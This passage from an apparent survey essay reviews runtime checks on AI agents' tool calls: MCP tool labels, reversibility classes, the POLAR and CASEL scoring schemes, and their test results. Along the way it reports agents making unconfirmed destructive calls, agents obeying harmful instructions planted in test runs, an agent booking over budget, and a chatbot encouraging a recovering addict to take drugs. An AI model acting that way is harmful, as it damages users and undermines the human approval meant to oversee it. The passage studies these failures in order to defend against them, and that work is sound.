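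The labels are only advisory and may be wrong, so Model Context Protocol (2026) advises developers to base safety guarantees on firmer controls. A tool without labels counts as destructive by default, which is cautious but covers a large share of tools. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, found that 26% of 98,291 tools had no labels, or 47% when they left out one publisher that supplied nearly half of the tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 59% of tools in a smaller random sample had no labels.

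Even an accurate label describes the tool, not the particular call. A tool that pays refunds has the same label whether it pays £40 or £4,000. The group that maintains the labels is considering whether programs should compute some of them separately for each call.

### Do models act on what they know about tools?

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built simulated tools with declared effects. They called a tool destructive if it deleted data, reached other people or moved money. The agent had to propose any call to a destructive tool and wait for the user to confirm it. They trained small models on office tasks, such as arranging meetings and sending email, then tested them in an online shop with tools the models had never seen.

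Before training, a model with 4 billion parameters made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks, and training almost eliminated them. In 547 shop tasks, the trained model completed more tasks than the original (83% against 74%), but it made 24 unconfirmed destructive calls, compared with the original's 7. It had apparently learned to request confirmation before using certain tools, rather than before any destructive action.

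Neither version was given the declared effects, so the researchers trained another with the effects written into the tool descriptions. They also varied the tools' names so that the model couldn't rely on them. This version made 19 unconfirmed destructive calls, which is not significantly fewer than 24. Teaching the model to decline requests that its tools couldn't fulfil increased the number of such calls in the shop, to 42 in one version and 64 in another. So these small models made little use of the labels, though much larger ones may do better. A check outside the model doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

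### Can the action be undone?

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action. Like the reachability penalties, the classes depend on whether the agent could return to its earlier state.

| Class | What recovery would take | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Reading a file |
| R1 | Restoring a saved state that no outsider has seen changed | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
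| R2 | A further action with a known, limited cost | Making a booking that has a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3 | Help from a person or outside process, or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to a system |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Sending a message to outsiders |

The program looks the tool up in a registry of 536 tools and adjusts its class to the details of the call. The class also depends on whether someone has saved the earlier state, so the program rates deleting a live database as far less serious if there is a good backup. By default it asks a person before any call in classes R2 to R4, and it puts unknown tools in R4.

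The ratings are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, and agreed with the registry on only 75. Sufi rated 67 of the others higher and six lower. These differences suggest that even people who know the scheme well can't yet apply it consistently, but they aren't an error rate, because nobody has established the right answers. The registry's ratings also differed from the MCP labels for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable labels. For 61 of those 118 tools, the choice of source determined whether the program would ask a person. It would ask about 41 of them only if it used the labels, and about the other 20 only if it used the registry.

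Waghmare and Sufi also applied the check to 2,158 recorded runs of an agent. In 29 of them, the agent had carried out a harmful instruction that the test's designers had planted, and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The check would have paused all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simple rule that requires approval before any change. All 11 extra pauses came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible disclosure of private data. In 1,209 harmless runs, the check would have triggered 1,904 requests for approval, nine more than the simple rule. It would have interrupted about 85% of the harmless runs that the agent had completed successfully.

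Their recovery experiments show why having an undo command isn't enough. In one, an agent edited a file, and a colleague then changed another paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work. Merging the two sets of changes preserved the colleague's work, but when both had edited the same line, the decision had to be left to a person. Similarly, deleting a database table that an agent had created by mistake also deleted a row that someone had added since.

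Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, score how well an action can be undone. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down which other tools could reverse the change, how confident they are in that, and what would be lost. Before a call runs, POLAR uses these rules and the current state of the database to look for a sequence of calls that would undo it. Each step of that sequence gets a score:

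- An exact reversal scores the author's confidence, which is at most 1.
- A change that can be reversed only under some condition scores the same if the condition holds, and 0 if it doesn't.
- A partial reversal scores confidence × (1 − loss).
- Using up something irreplaceable, or affecting anything outside the system, scores 0.

The sequence gets the score of its worst step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no sequence. Suppose an agent wants to change a flight, and the author is 95% confident that changing it back would work, with a loss of 10%. The score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so POLAR allows the call. With a loss of 20%, the score would be 0.76, and POLAR would block it.

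Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with 150 runs for each combination of model and business. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations. Most of the larger gains were for weaker models at the airline, where one model's score rose from 0.35 to 0.46. In the shop, a stronger model's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR had blocked that model's attempts to process returns and exchanges 253 times, although customers often have good reason to ask for these.

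The tests don't show how much harm POLAR prevented. It blocked 1,745 calls, but nobody checked which were harmful, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. In a further test at the airline, the researchers accepted only exact reversals as ways to undo a change. None of the airline's tools had an exact reversal, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The task score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. At least for this weak model, the careful scoring may have achieved no more than blocking almost all changes would have.

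### Multiplying the chance of error by its severity

An action can be impossible to undo and still not matter much. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, describe a check that also estimates how likely a call is to be wrong and how bad the result would be. A person gives each tool a base severity, which the check adjusts for the scope of the call, such as the number of records or the amount of money:

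severity = base severity × scope factor, with a maximum of 1

risk = estimated chance of error × severity

If the user's intention is unclear, CASEL asks the user a question. If its information is out of date, it looks again. Otherwise it compares up to four options, which are to run the call, verify it, try it in an isolated copy of the system, or ask a person to approve it. It chooses the option with the lowest

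cost = share of risk that remains × risk + computing cost + cost of interrupting people

Suppose the parcel company's agent has to refund a customer £40. It should write `pay_refund(order=48213, amount=40.00)`, but it might leave out the decimal point and write `amount=4000`. Say the estimated chance of error is 20% for both calls, and the refund tool has a base severity of 0.3. If the scope factor is 0.2 for £40 and 3 for £4,000, the severities are 0.06 and 0.9, and the risks are 0.012 and 0.18.

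In the simulation, verification leaves 42% of the risk and human approval leaves 4%. With the paper's standard weights, the fixed costs are 0.020 for verification and 0.054 for human approval. A payment can't be tried out in a copy. CASEL considers human approval only when the severity is at least 0.55.

| Option | Cost for `40.00` | Cost for `4000` |
|---|---|---|
| Run the call | **0.012** | 0.180 |
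| Verify it | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| Ask a person to approve it | Not available | **0.061** |

CASEL therefore pays the £40 at once but asks a person about the £4,000. The calls differ by a single character, the decimal point. The check needs a scope factor that accounts for the amount, but not an estimate of how often careful employees leave out a decimal point.

Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL on simulated actions, using 20 sets of 6,000 runs with 20 actions each. They counted an error as serious if its severity was at least 0.45. All the methods in the table except the first had the same options and computing budget.

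| How the system chose which actions to check | Runs with a serious error | Average harm per run | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0.428 | 0% |
| Highest chance of error first | 14.8% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Highest severity first | 4.4% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Highest risk first | 5.8% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 0.123 | 8.7% |

Taking severity into account helped a lot, but simply checking the riskiest actions first prevented slightly more harm than CASEL did. The main advantage of CASEL's formula was that it needed about 30% fewer human approvals.

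The simulation assumes that each check works as well as intended. Its assumption that human approval removes 96% of errors seems optimistic. The July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but people who see many warnings can stop reading them. The Citigroup trader overrode hundreds of warnings without scrolling down. When Zhang and colleagues halved the effectiveness of every check, the share of runs with a serious error rose from 7.0% to 21.0%.

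### Wrong estimates and rare disasters

Errors in the severity estimates do similar damage. Halving the estimates raised the share of runs with a serious error to 18.8%. Real estimates could be off by much more, because people can include only the effects they know about. A reasonable person might have given a low severity to the permissions change behind the Cloudflare outage. POLAR has the same weakness, and may approve an irreversible call if the author forgets that a tool also sends an email.

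CASEL's rule is also poorly suited to rare disasters. In the refund example, verification removes 58% of the risk but carries a penalty of 0.020, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 0.034. Since severity is capped at 1, a call with an estimated chance of error below 3.4% always runs unchecked, even if an error would bankrupt the company. The main tests used lower weights, which reduce this threshold to 2%. A developer could remove the cap on severity so that a huge loss outweighs a tiny probability. But the decision might then depend on whether the chance of error is one in a million or one in a billion, and the 40,000 actions used to calibrate the estimates are too few to distinguish the two.

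Zhang and colleagues offer an optional guarantee that limits the average loss from calls that run directly. It tries several limits on risk and accepts one only if the measured loss plus a margin for sampling error is low enough. The margin is

√(ln(K/δ) / 2n)

where K is the number of limits tried, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong, and n is the number of recorded calls that would have run directly. With 20 limits, a δ of 10% and about 28,000 such calls, the margin is 0.01. Reducing it to one in a million would take about 2.6 trillion calls.

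### Harm without a dangerous call

Tool calls that are each acceptable alone can cause harm together. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but the total exceeds the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, leaving the customer with a non-refundable flight. A check that looked at each booking separately could have approved both, just as a limit on each order would have missed Knight Capital's millions of small trades.

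Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL with a risk budget for the agent's whole task, and the share of runs with a serious error rose from 7.0% to 11.8% with the same amount of computing. Once the agent had used up its budget, the system used its checks on whatever came next, including actions with little risk. The budget was also inaccurate, because the true expected harm was higher than the estimate for 54% of the actions that ran directly. A limit on a quantity that the program can add up exactly, such as the total price of the trip, would avoid this inaccuracy.

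Persuasion is harder to check, because a chatbot can do harm without calling any tool. The model that encouraged a recovering addict to take drugs did so just by writing a reply. A developer could treat every reply as an action, but checking for reversibility wouldn't pick out the harmful ones, because no reply can be undone once someone has read it. To estimate severity, the check would need information about how vulnerable the reader is. Even that wouldn't be enough for the biased writing assistant, because each of its suggestions might be harmless on its own.
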